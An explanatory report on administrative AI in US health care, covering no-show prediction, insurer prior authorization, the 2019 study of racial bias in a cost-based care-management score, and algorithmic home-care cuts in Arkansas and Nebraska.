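# Administrative AI in Health Care: How Scheduling, Triage, Billing and Allocation Software Shapes Access to Care

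## What administrative AI does in health care and how widely it is used

Administrative AI is software that makes predictions, rankings or decisions about running health care, such as who gets which appointment, who moves up a waiting list, whether an insurer pays and how a hospital collects its bills. It does not diagnose or treat patients. Hospitals have used predictive models for decades. More recently they have added generative AI, which writes text, to suggest billing codes and draft requests to insurers.

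Device regulators in the United States oversee many clinical models, but administrative models are generally unregulated, according to *How Patients Distinguish Between Clinical and Administrative Predictive Models in Health Care* (2024). Becker argues in *Regulatory Gap in Health Tech* that an algorithm for allocating beds or clinicians' time affects who gets care and how much they get, though it does not endanger an individual the way a faulty cancer-detection algorithm does.

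### From referral to bill

In an invented but ordinary American case, a family doctor refers a woman to a hospital for an MRI scan of her knee, and surgery may follow. When a clerk books the scan, software in the hospital's electronic health record (the system that holds charts, appointments and test results) scores how likely she is to miss it. If the score is high, the hospital might phone to remind her, or it might book a second patient into the same slot on the chance that one of them will not come.

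Some hospitals keep an electronic waitlist that messages waiting patients when an earlier appointment opens, so the software's settings determine who hears about it. If a patient needs an operation, a model may predict how long it will take, and the hospital uses that prediction to set the operating room's schedule for the day.

Her insurer requires prior authorization, meaning it must approve the surgery before it will pay. The hospital may use generative AI to write the request. The insurer's software may approve the request immediately or pass it to a human reviewer.

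After the operation, another program suggests billing codes from her chart. Another model may estimate her "propensity to pay", which the billing office can use to decide how to pursue payment. None of these programs diagnoses or treats her knee. Bipartisan Policy Center's *AI 101* also lists administrative software that matches patients with doctors, flags suspicious claims and forecasts how many beds will be free.

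### What these systems have in common

Most of the predictive systems compute a score from records, then use a threshold or a ranking to determine what action to take.

*Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* (Laverty, McCawley and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at a hospital trust in England, where nine outpatient services tried an American supplier's model for predicting missed appointments. The model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many small decision trees. The supplier trained it in the United States and then tuned it on about 18 months of local data. It used the details of an appointment and the patient's appointment history to produce a score between 0 and 1. Clerical staff saw patients sorted into low, medium and high risk, and phoned the high-risk group first. The trust chose the cut-offs after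 looking at early results, so that a suitable number of patients would appear as high risk, which means the label depends partly on how long a worklist the managers wanted.

Let *x* be a patient's record and *s(x)* the model's estimate of some outcome, such as the probability of a missed visit. Staff act when *s(x)* is at or above a threshold *t*. If a programme has only *K* places and gives them to the patients with the highest scores, *t* is the score of the *K*th patient, and each patient who moves into the top *K* displaces another.

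Small design choices have consequences because giving one patient an earlier appointment means another patient does not get it. Insurance approvals are not limited in the same way, since approving one patient's knee operation does not prevent the next patient's from being approved. But reviewers' hours are limited, and a request that the software does not approve has to wait for a reviewer.

### Terms

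A model's *prediction target* is the recorded quantity that developers train it to predict, such as a missed appointment or next year's medical costs. Often the target is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. The best-known example is a commercial score that health systems use to pick patients for "high-risk care management", a programme of extra support. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) explains that such scores often predict future medical spending as a proxy for medical need. Even an entry in a medical chart can be a proxy. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) points out that whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes depends partly on how often that person sees a doctor. A model trained on diagnoses will therefore underestimate diabetes among people who seldom go.

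A *threshold* is the score above or below which a patient gets different treatment. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) describes two American trials in which staff phoned patients whose predicted chance of missing a visit was around 15% or higher. A *false negative* is a person whom the system should have flagged but did not, such as a very ill patient whom the care-management score misses because their predicted spending is low. Lowering the threshold produces fewer false negatives, but more effort goes to people who did not need it.

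*Disparate impact* is a worse result for a protected group under a rule that is neutral on its face, regardless of intent. The spending score is also an example of this. *Risk Scores* revisits an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues, who concluded that Black patients were less likely to enter the programme than white patients with the same need.

A *feedback loop* arises when a model's decisions change the data later used to train or judge it. *Patient Versus Algorithm* (The Regulatory Review, 2023) describes an alleged case involving Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic health records. Epic's no-show tool used earlier no-shows as an input. It apparently encouraged clinics to double-book low-income patients, who miss more visits because of trouble with transport, childcare and time off work. Double-booking risked causing more missed visits, which would lead to more double-booking.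 The mechanism is plausible, but *Patient Versus Algorithm* presents it as a risk and does not report how often it has happened.

### In what sense this is an alignment problem

AI researchers call it an alignment problem when a system pursues something other than what people wanted from it. They often mean systems much more capable than a scheduling model, but administrative software has a mundane version of the problem, in which a model is fitted to a database column that measures something other than what the hospital is trying to achieve.

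The substitution is usually innocent. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) describes how it happened with the care-management score. The aim was to find the patients with the greatest health needs. "Health needs" is ambiguous and hard to quantify, whereas costs are easy to observe and seem to rise with illness, so the task became predicting who would be expensive. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) calls the gap between the intended target and the predicted one "target misalignment", and reports that it is often considerable in practice. Obermeyer and colleagues write in their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), that in their experience algorithms "aimed at the wrong target" are far more common than algorithms that aim at the right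 one but miss it for underserved groups.

Ordinary accuracy tests will not detect this problem, because they compare predicted costs with actual costs. If the model predicts low costs for a very ill patient and her spending is low, the prediction counts as correct, even though she is a false negative when the question is who needs help.

A more medical-looking target does not always solve the problem either. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) describes a neural network that Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained in 1995 on pneumonia patients' deaths to inform decisions about hospital admission. The network predicted deaths well, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But doctors had often sent some high-risk patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive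 treatment improved their chances, so the network rated those patients as low-risk. The death records were accurate, but the hospital needed to know each patient's risk of death if everyone received the same care, and no hospital has a record of that.

Some complaints about these systems, though, concern how a prediction is used rather than a badly chosen target, and a model that looks harmful under one policy may be harmless or helpful under another. A hospital that double-books based on no-show scores may get the full clinic it wants, while the patients who turn up face the crowding, even if the predictions are accurate. Flagel lists an American academic health system that took its vendor's no-show model, rejected overbooking on equity grounds, and tried using the scores for outreach to patients.

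### How many hospitals and insurers use it

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's information technology survey. ONC, the federal health information technology office, analysed two years of it in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). Among hospitals that used predictive AI, billing and scheduling were the fastest-growing uses. The share using it for billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) gives figures for 2025.

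| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 58% | 51% | 55% |
| Hospitals using predictive AI | 66% | 71% | 69% |
| Use for billing | 36% of those hospitals | 61% of those hospitals | 53% of all hospitals |
| Use for scheduling | 51% of those hospitals | 67% of those hospitals | 53% of all hospitals |

Hospitals' use of predictive AI for billing and scheduling probably kept growing in 2025, although the 2025 column looks like a decline. Richwine and colleagues report use as a share of all hospitals, while ONC reported it as a share of hospitals that already used predictive AI. Multiplying ONC's percentages together shows that roughly 24% of all hospitals used predictive AI for billing in 2023 and 43% in 2024. For scheduling, the figures are about 34% and 48%. It is hard to know how much use grew in 2025 because the surveys were also counted differently. The 2025 figures include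 software outside the electronic health record, which ONC's did not, and this raises them. They also count "don't know" answers about adoption as non-use, which lowers them, whereas ONC left those answers out.

The samples are large. ONC's adoption rates are based on 2,425 hospitals in 2023 and 2,080 in 2024, and its figures for particular uses on 1,696 and 1,587. The 2025 analysis covers 2,203. The analysts weighted the answers to account for hospitals that did not reply. A bigger concern is that the answers are imprecise. One person at each hospital, typically the chief information officer, ticks a box for "facilitate scheduling", which could mean that one clinic uses AI this way or that all of them do. Some respondents also seem to answer inconsistently. In 2025, 1,712 hospitals reported at least one use that the survey classes as predictive, but only 1,605 reported using predictive AI.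 One decision at a hospital chain's headquarters can also change the answers of many hospitals at once, which ONC gives as part of the reason for the large swings it found in the use of tools from outside vendors and tools that hospitals built themselves.

Adoption is also uneven. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The figure was 90% among hospitals using the leading electronic health record vendor and 50% among all others. Most hospitals with predictive AI get at least some of it from their record vendor, so one company's choice of inputs for a score that predicts missed appointments can affect patients at many hospitals.

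Hospitals have adopted generative AI faster. Richwine and colleagues found that by 2025, 45% of hospitals used it to generate or suggest billing codes and 30% used it to write prior authorization requests. The American Hospital Association (2026) kept questions about AI in its latest questionnaire, so comparable figures over several years may become available.

Billing is the fastest-growing use in ONC's figures, but patients are least comfortable with models that predict whether they will pay their bills. *How Patients Distinguish Between Clinical and Administrative Predictive Models* reports on a national survey from late 2021, with 1,488 adults in the analysis. Only 21.6% were comfortable with such a model, compared with 36.6% for one that predicts missed appointments and 55.8% for one that diagnoses stroke in an emergency.

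The main source on insurers' use of AI is a survey that sixteen states conducted between late 2024 and January 2025 under their legal powers to examine companies. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' standard-setting body, published the findings as *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. Of 93 companies, 78 (84%) were using AI. Among the 76 that sold individual coverage, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, and 29 of them had it in production. Nine were using, planning or exploring AI to deny requests, and four of them had it in production. One insurer said its model would either approve a request automatically or send it to a human for normal review.

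Insurers gave these answers about themselves, though the states promised not to use them to judge whether a company was complying with the law, which probably encouraged candour. The definition of AI matters more, because it excluded scorecards that use fixed rules to turn a person's characteristics into a decision. An insurer that used such software to turn down requests could truthfully have answered no.

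### The case for using it

The argument for this software starts with wasted appointments. *From No-Show Prediction to Operational Action* explains that when dental patients miss an appointment without cancelling in time, they leave a slot that somebody on the waiting list could have filled, and the list grows longer. Flagel puts the average no-show rate at about 23% across four decades of studies worldwide. Staff cannot phone everyone, so it seems sensible to phone the people most likely to forget.

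Trials give this some support. In a review that Flagel summarises, phoning patients whom a model had picked out cut no-shows by a median of 39% across three randomized trials. Text messages cut them by 9% in a single very large trial. But *From prediction to practice* describes a randomized test at a university hospital in which 21.9% of patients in the phone-call group missed their MRI appointments, against 22.0% of the rest. Staff reached only 158 of the 274 people they called. In the English pilot, Laverty and colleagues found a significant fall in missed appointments at three of the nine services in the first phase, but all three were also taking other measures to reduce them at the time. According to Flagel, no study has directly compared targeted reminders with reminders for everybody. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit comes from the prediction and how much from the phone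 call.

The evidence for filling the gaps by overbooking is weaker. *Preventing patient absenteeism*, a study at a clinic for US military veterans, estimated that predictive overbooking could have raised the use of the clinic's capacity from 62% to 97%. The estimate was calculated from past records, and the clinic did not test it by double-booking patients. Earlier computer simulations discussed in the study suggested that overbooking would reduce idle time for staff but cause longer waits and more overtime on days when too many patients came.

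There is better evidence that prediction can shorten waits around surgery. *Artificial Intelligence in Operating Room Management*, a review, includes a randomized trial with 683 colorectal and gynaecological patients at one American centre. A model predicted the length of each operation more accurately than the usual method, and patients in the model's arm waited less. The time between operations did not change. This is one trial in two specialties, but it measured waiting time, which patients would notice.

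There is much less evidence about how AI affects paperwork. Insurers told NAIC that they use AI to take in authorization requests and are exploring its use for summarizing clinical notes. An immediate approval spares the patient a wait. Richwine and colleagues see potential for administrative tools to reduce burnout and improve hospitals' margins. However, their survey covered which tools hospitals use but not how many hours those tools save.

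## Allocating extra care by predicted cost, length of stay or need

In a care management programme, a nurse might phone a man with diabetes and heart failure every week, check his prescriptions and get him seen quickly when he gets worse. The nurses and extra appointments are expensive, so a health system can offer the programme to only a small share of its patients.

Ideally, the health system would pick the patients whom the programme would help most. That is hard to estimate, because nobody can observe how the same patient would fare both with the programme and without it. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, as Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues explain in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Vendors sell risk scores that predict which patients those will be. By industry estimates,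 these tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

Their paper examined the spending-based score described earlier. Its findings are historical and cover one vendor's product as one academic hospital used it between 2013 and 2015. The study is still worth close attention because the researchers had data that outsiders rarely get: the score's inputs, its prediction target, the scores themselves and the patients' later outcomes.

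### The 2019 study

The sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, observed over about 100,000 patient-years. All had insurance, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people.

The model was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next year from one year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. The vendor had left race out of the inputs. The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary care doctor background information and asked the doctor to consider enrolment.

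Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally sick. If *H* is a patient's health and *R* is the score, an unbiased score would satisfy

E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, White],

meaning that average health at any given score does not depend on race. Their main measure of health was the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

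A count of conditions depends on who gets a diagnosis, so the researchers also looked at blood pressure and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes control, was 0.6 percentage points higher, which the researchers equate with a 30% difference in death rates, based on earlier research.

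The score appeared to predict costs accurately for both Black and White patients, though. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later averaged $35,541 a year in costs and White patients $34,059. This result is consistent with the earlier one because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had lower costs from inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs from emergency visits and dialysis.

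The study does not establish why. The authors suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, jobs and childcare even when they are insured, and that distrust of doctors or discrimination by them also reduces the care Black patients get. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

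Counting patients by race would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so a hospital checking for under-representation might have concluded that the score was biased in their favor. They were over-represented because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses compared with 1.2 for White patients, but their share should have been even higher given how sick they were.

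The researchers used a simulation to estimate the size of the shortfall. They took a White patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick, which raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The often-quoted 46.5% figure measures how uneven the original selection was and is not a forecast of what a better model would do. The swaps used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which is not available in advance. They also ran in only one direction, so a sick White patient below the threshold could not replace a healthier patient above it. A separate experiment in the paper estimates what a different model could achieve, and its result is smaller.

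### Why accurate cost predictions do not close the gap

The mechanism is easy to work through with made-up numbers. Suppose a patient's yearly cost *c* equals need *n* multiplied by access *a*:

*c* = *n* × *a*

Access here means the fraction of needed care that a patient gets. It is 1.0 for group A and 0.75 for group B. A patient's cost is need (*n*) times access (*a*), and the programme admits everyone whose cost is at least 10, so a patient gets in when *n* ≥ 10/*a*. The minimum need is therefore 10 in group A and about 13.3 in group B. A patient in group B with a need of 12 costs only 9 and stays out, while a healthier patient in group A with a need of 10 gets in.

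This example already assumes that the software predicts cost perfectly. Patients who score 10 go on to cost exactly 10 in both groups, so the score passes the cost check. But at that score, patients in group B are a third sicker than those in the other group.

Better prediction can create the gap. Suppose a cruder model uses data on need, such as diagnoses, but has no data on access. If the two groups are the same size and equally sick, its best estimate of cost is *n* × 0.875, using the average access. It admits everyone with a need of at least 11.4 (10/0.875) from either group. Its cost predictions are too low for group A and too high for group B. Then the developers add last year's spending to the inputs, which reveals who has poor access. The predictions become exact, so the new model does better on the usual accuracy tests, but the need required for entry changes to 10 for group A and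 13.3 for group B.

This is also why leaving race out of the inputs did not protect anyone, since past spending already reflected differences in access. Lowering the threshold does not help much either. At a threshold of 7.5, group A patients enter at a need of 7.5 and group B patients at 10, so group B patients must still be a third sicker to qualify. The programme could admit both groups at the same level of need by setting a threshold of 10 for group A and 7.5 for group B, but treating patients differently because of their group raises legal problems.

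Real cases are more complicated than this example, and the number of chronic conditions is only a rough measure of need. Still, the actual figures are close to the invented ones. If patients with 4.8 and 3.8 conditions have about the same cost, Black patients' relative access would be 3.8/4.8, or 0.79. The formula does not include race, and it disadvantages anyone who gets less care than they need, including a White patient who lives two hours from the nearest specialist.

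### Changing the prediction target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. One predicted total costs and another predicted "avoidable" costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. For each model, they looked at the patients with the top 3% of scores in data held back from training.

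| Prediction target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from predicting total costs to predicting chronic conditions nearly doubles the Black share of the selected group. The group's share of total spending falls by about a quarter, but its share of avoidable costs barely changes, from 18.7% to 18.2%.

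That comparison weakens the best argument for predicting cost, which is that these programmes exist partly to save money. According to the authors, care management works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and it tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that cared only about its budget would therefore have more reason to predict avoidable costs than total costs. Still, the vendor's choice was conventional. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used scores by how well they predicted cost.

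The researchers then contacted the vendor, which repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It confirmed that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, an excess of 48,772 conditions. In an experiment on past records, the two teams kept the model's inputs and training process but changed the target to an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The paper describes a plan to put improvements into later versions of the product, but it has no data on whom hospitals enrolled afterwards.

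The vendor's public response was less accommodating. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identifies the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. In October 2019 New York's insurance regulator and health commissioner told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." It added that the product also uses more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care. The claim about cost is true, but hospitals were using the prediction to decide who needed help.

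The study's definition of bias also spread to other vendors. Milliman (2020) used it to test its own risk models the following year.

Some health systems have since built scores with other targets. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine-learning model at UC Davis Health in California. It predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned hospital stay or an emergency visit in the next 12 months. Patients who score 60 or more go to care managers, who decide with the patient's doctor whether to offer the programme. UC Davis chose 60 based on how many patients its outreach staff could handle.

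The team compared the model's predictions with what happened to 114,311 patients. The model still underestimated risk for some groups. Gupta and colleagues' coefficients imply that, around the middle of the model's probability scale, Black and Hispanic patients had about 14% higher odds of hospitalization than White patients with the same score. The odds were about 19% higher for people in the least healthy quarter of neighbourhoods than for those in the healthiest quarter.

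The same evaluation also measured what share of the patients who had an unplanned hospital stay the model had flagged. It had flagged 51% of the Black patients, 39% of the White patients, 35% of the Hispanic patients and 30% of the Asian American and Pacific Islander patients. Black patients went to hospital about twice as often as White patients, so more of them scored above 60, even though the score underestimated their risk. Hispanic patients did worse than White patients on both measures.

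UC Davis kept the threshold at 60 and changed its outreach instead. For example, staff began calling at different times of the month after patients said they had competing priorities and could not always answer the phone. The evaluation did not test whether the new outreach got more people into the programme or kept them out of hospital.

Predicting hospital use is probably better than predicting total cost, because a patient can go to an emergency department without ever having been referred to a specialist. But hospital use is still a measure of care received. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, published in 2026, warns that such proxy outcomes can capture patterns of access rather than the burden of disease.

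Some research has also compared targets before anyone builds a full system. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) proposes a measure called AEquity, which is based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. The researchers tried it on total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. Among the patients predicted to be at highest risk, Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on the measure when the target was total costs. When the target was chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A developer could run such a check early, when the target is still easy to change.

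However, the racial differences among lower-risk patients were statistically significant for every target, including chronic conditions. That could matter in a programme like the one in the 2019 study, where doctors reviewed everyone above the 55th percentile. The chronic-conditions measure also does not show which patients a nurse would help. Cost, hospital use and illness are all proxies for that benefit, and a very sick patient might gain less from the programme than a moderately sick patient who keeps running out of insulin.

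### Length of stay at the University of Chicago

In Chicago, the model predicted what the hospital cared about, and the problem came from how managers planned to use the prediction. Nordling reports in *A fairer way forward for AI in health care* that data scientists began training a machine-learning model at the end of 2017 on three years of records from the University of Chicago's hospital system, to predict how long patients would stay. The hospital would then assign case managers to the patients most likely to leave early, so that a missing form or a late ride home did not keep them in the hospital an extra day.

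The first version used clinical data. Marshall Chin, a doctor and health-care ethicist who worked on the project, explains in UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal* that adding patients' zip codes made the predictions more accurate. Patients from poor or mostly African American neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so they would have had lower priority, and the case managers would have gone disproportionately to whiter, richer and better educated patients.

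The team does not seem to have known why the stays differed. Nordling mentions that patients from poorer areas might have arrived with more severe conditions, or that doctors might have been less likely to prescribe them the drugs they needed. Longer stays would be medically justified if the patients were sicker, but if they were undertreated, using the model would have meant giving them less help because they had received worse treatment.

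The analysts noticed the problem before it affected who got a case manager. Chin says they were "horrified" and went on to work with the hospital's diversity and equity committee on formal checks for later algorithms. The evidence is an insider's account, without figures for how many patients would have lost out. It is good evidence that an ordinary efficiency project can go wrong this way, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

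As with the cruder model in the made-up example, the extra input improved accuracy but also skewed the allocation. To fix the problem, the developers in the cost case needed a new target, whereas the Chicago hospital could have kept its target, and even the zip codes, and sent case managers to the patients with the *longest* predicted stays. The same correlation would then have directed more help to poor neighbourhoods. Whether that would have freed as many beds depends on how much of a long stay comes from obstacles that a case manager can remove, which a prediction of length of stay does not measure.

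As another option, Chin suggests adjusting the thresholds so that different groups receive equal resources. He also raises a problem that no threshold can fix. Poorer patients in Chicago often split their care between the university hospital and the public Cook County hospital, so the university's records on them have gaps and predictions about them are likely to be less accurate.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas and Nebraska

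Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, pays for aides who help disabled and elderly people at home. States have to decide how much help each person gets. Arkansas used a fixed formula to make that decision, sorting people by their answers to a questionnaire. Unlike the models above, the formula did not learn from patients' records or predict anything.

The change came in stages, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*. Until 2013 a state nurse visited, asked roughly 30 questions and set the hours of care. From 2013 the nurse asked more than 280 questions but still set the hours. From January 2016 the nurse asked the questions, but software placed the person in one of 23 "resource utilization groups", which determined the hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* describes the method as an "objective tool".

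Disabled residents who sued the state alleged that the switch had cut their hours of care by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Their lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid, said that most recipients went from about eight hours a day to about five, according to Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* reports that nearly half of recipients lost hours. These figures come from the plaintiffs' side and do not match exactly, but all of them describe large cuts.

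One of those affected was Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. She needed an aide to help her get out of bed, use the bathroom and bathe (Lecher, 2018, *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*). After the 2016 cut, she sometimes had nobody to help her use the toilet, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In the same report, De Liban describes clients who developed bedsores because no one came to turn them.

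The lawsuit succeeded on procedural grounds. Seven recipients sued in January 2017, and within two weeks a judge temporarily barred the state from cutting their hours under the formula. In May 2018 the judge ruled that the state had not given the public proper notice of the change, and barred it from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule correctly. The ruling was not based on whether the 23 groups reflected what people needed. The state responded with an emergency rule that let it keep using the formula. The judge held the state in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding by five votes to two, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

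Arkansas then replaced the groups with an estimate of how many minutes of assistance each person needed, a plan described in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Agencies late to get Medicaid proposals*. The litigators' account, *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, calls the new system less complex but says that it found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) reports that the state settled a later suit over reduced and terminated services and agreed to changes meant to prevent improper cuts.

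Nebraska is having a similar dispute over interRAI, an assessment it introduced in 2025 for people with developmental disabilities. The answers produce a number, called a case-mix index, that determines the person's funding tier, apparently also by a fixed formula. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that of roughly 3,400 people already receiving services, more than half kept the same funding, about a quarter moved up a tier and almost 600 moved down. The state says 717 more people have gained access to services since the change. Dow (2026), summarizing an NBC News investigation, gives a later figure of almost 900 people with cuts.

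Those totals are evidence against some families' suspicion that the tool is only a budget cut, but individual cases are still troubling. Doug Straub, 45, cannot speak or walk and eats through a tube. He received the most severe scores for daily activities and cognition, yet his index was 1.06, within the intermediate range of 0.76 to 1.23. Funding for his day programme fell by about half, and he now shares an aide with two other people. The assessor had marked behaviours such as wandering and verbal abuse as "not present", but his father points out that Doug is physically incapable of them.

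Another man, Will Safranek, had an index of 1.23, 0.01 short of the next tier. His father listed 49 problems with the assessment, and the state changed several answers, but the index stayed the same. Susan Browne found that more than half of the answers about her two sons were wrong. The assessor had recorded that they could eat and use the bathroom with minimal supervision, but both need constant help.

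By the end of January 2026, 238 families had appealed. The state had closed 107 of the cases, upholding its decision in 61, and the other 46 had been withdrawn or dismissed. It had not reversed any decision on appeal, though Flatwater Free Press notes that officials adjusted the assessment before a hearing in some of the withdrawn and dismissed cases. It is not clear how many of those people got their funding back.

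In April, Nebraska's legislature required training for assessors and a supervisor's review of any assessment that lowers a person's tier. In August, the state hired a consulting firm, Alvarez & Marsal, to review the tool (Dunker, 2026, *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool*). The next day, *Advocates of Nebraska’s ‘most vulnerable’ call on Pillen to pause funding cuts* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that families, advocates and four state lawmakers had gathered to ask the governor to halt the cuts until the review was finished.

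One advantage of a fixed formula over a learned model is that a person with the questionnaire and the rules can recompute the result by hand. But a formula is harder to test. Researchers could compare the hospital's cost score with later costs and illness. A formula that assigns 35 hours a week makes no prediction to check, so someone has to find out separately whether 35 hours is enough.

### Would people allocate care more fairly?

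A common objection is that human judgment, the alternative to software, is also biased. Becker notes that hospitals may adopt allocation algorithms because they worry about biased clinicians. The 2019 study allows a partial test of this objection, because the score only recommended patients and doctors largely decided who was enrolled.

The doctors did little to correct the racial disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%.

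The people who enrolled were also not especially sick. They were 1.3% of the sample and had 3.3% of its active chronic conditions. If the hospital had instead enrolled the 1.3% with the highest predicted costs, it would have captured 4.7% of the conditions, but slightly fewer of the patients would have been Black (17.2%) than among those who actually enrolled. Enrolling the 1.3% with the worst predicted health would have captured 7.6% of the conditions, and 29.2% of that group would have been Black.

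This comparison is not quite fair, because the doctors received prompts only about patients whom the score had already flagged, and enrolment also depended on factors such as which clinic a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home. A doctor might also know that a patient with six conditions is managing well and that another with three is not. Even so, the results count against the idea that giving doctors the final say will fix a skewed score.

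The evidence from home care is weaker. Nurses in Arkansas may have used their discretion inconsistently or unfairly, and a standard questionnaire is a reasonable response to that. But many people's hours fell sharply when the state introduced the formula, and a state can standardize its decisions without cutting total hours. Neither the cuts nor the state's use of the word "objective" shows whether formulas are better or worse than nurses at allocating care. A fair test would compare how nurses and the formula divide the same number of hours.

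A bad formula affects everyone in the state whose care it helps decide, while a nurse who underestimates people's needs affects only the people she visits. Repairs to software can also reach widely. Changing what one algorithm predicted cut the measured bias by 84% across a national dataset. By contrast, Tech Policy Press points out that a person who wins an appeal over home care gets their own hours back, but the algorithm stays the same for the next person.

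## Scheduling appointments by predicted no-shows

No-show models mostly avoid the problem with spending scores, because missed appointments are what a clinic actually wants to predict. Deciding what to do about a patient who will probably not come is harder.

### From attendance records to a probability

A hospital may have no ready-made list of which patients turned up. At University Hospital Zurich, the site of the MRI phone-call trial mentioned earlier, the booking system stored a log of status changes such as "requested" and "completed". *From prediction to practice* describes how the team turned 300,862 log entries into 48,024 appointments, each marked as kept or missed. An appointment counted as missed if the patient gave less than two days' notice, because staff would struggle to refill the slot in that time. The first version of this conversion agreed with hand-collected records only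 59% of the time, but after many corrections agreement rose to 99.7%. A hospital that skipped this check could easily train a model on incorrect attendance records.

The Zurich team then gave the model 14 facts about each appointment and patient. They included the hour, the reason for the scan, how far ahead the patient had booked, age, sex, marital status, occupation, distance from the hospital and the share of earlier appointments the patient had missed. The simplest way to turn such facts into a probability is logistic regression:

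*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), where η = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a fact about the appointment, and each β is a weight that the developers fit to past appointments. For example, a positive weight on "days booked in advance" means that the predicted chance of a no-show rises the further ahead the appointment is booked.

The predictions are not very good. Zurich's best model scored 0.65 on past data and 0.61 over 13 months of live use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the past data, about four of the ten patients it ranked riskiest each week missed their scans, compared with fewer than two in a random ten. The most informative input was whether the reason for the scan had been left blank. Blank reasons then became much rarer, which probably helps explain why the model got worse.

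Epic's no-show model, which more than 142 health care organizations use, did no better in an outside test. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) tested the model's first version on 92,457 patients at 12 community clinics in north Texas, where it scored 0.58. Its predictions were too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Flagel reports a score of about 0.65 for the second version at Mount Sinai in New York, on days without severe weather.

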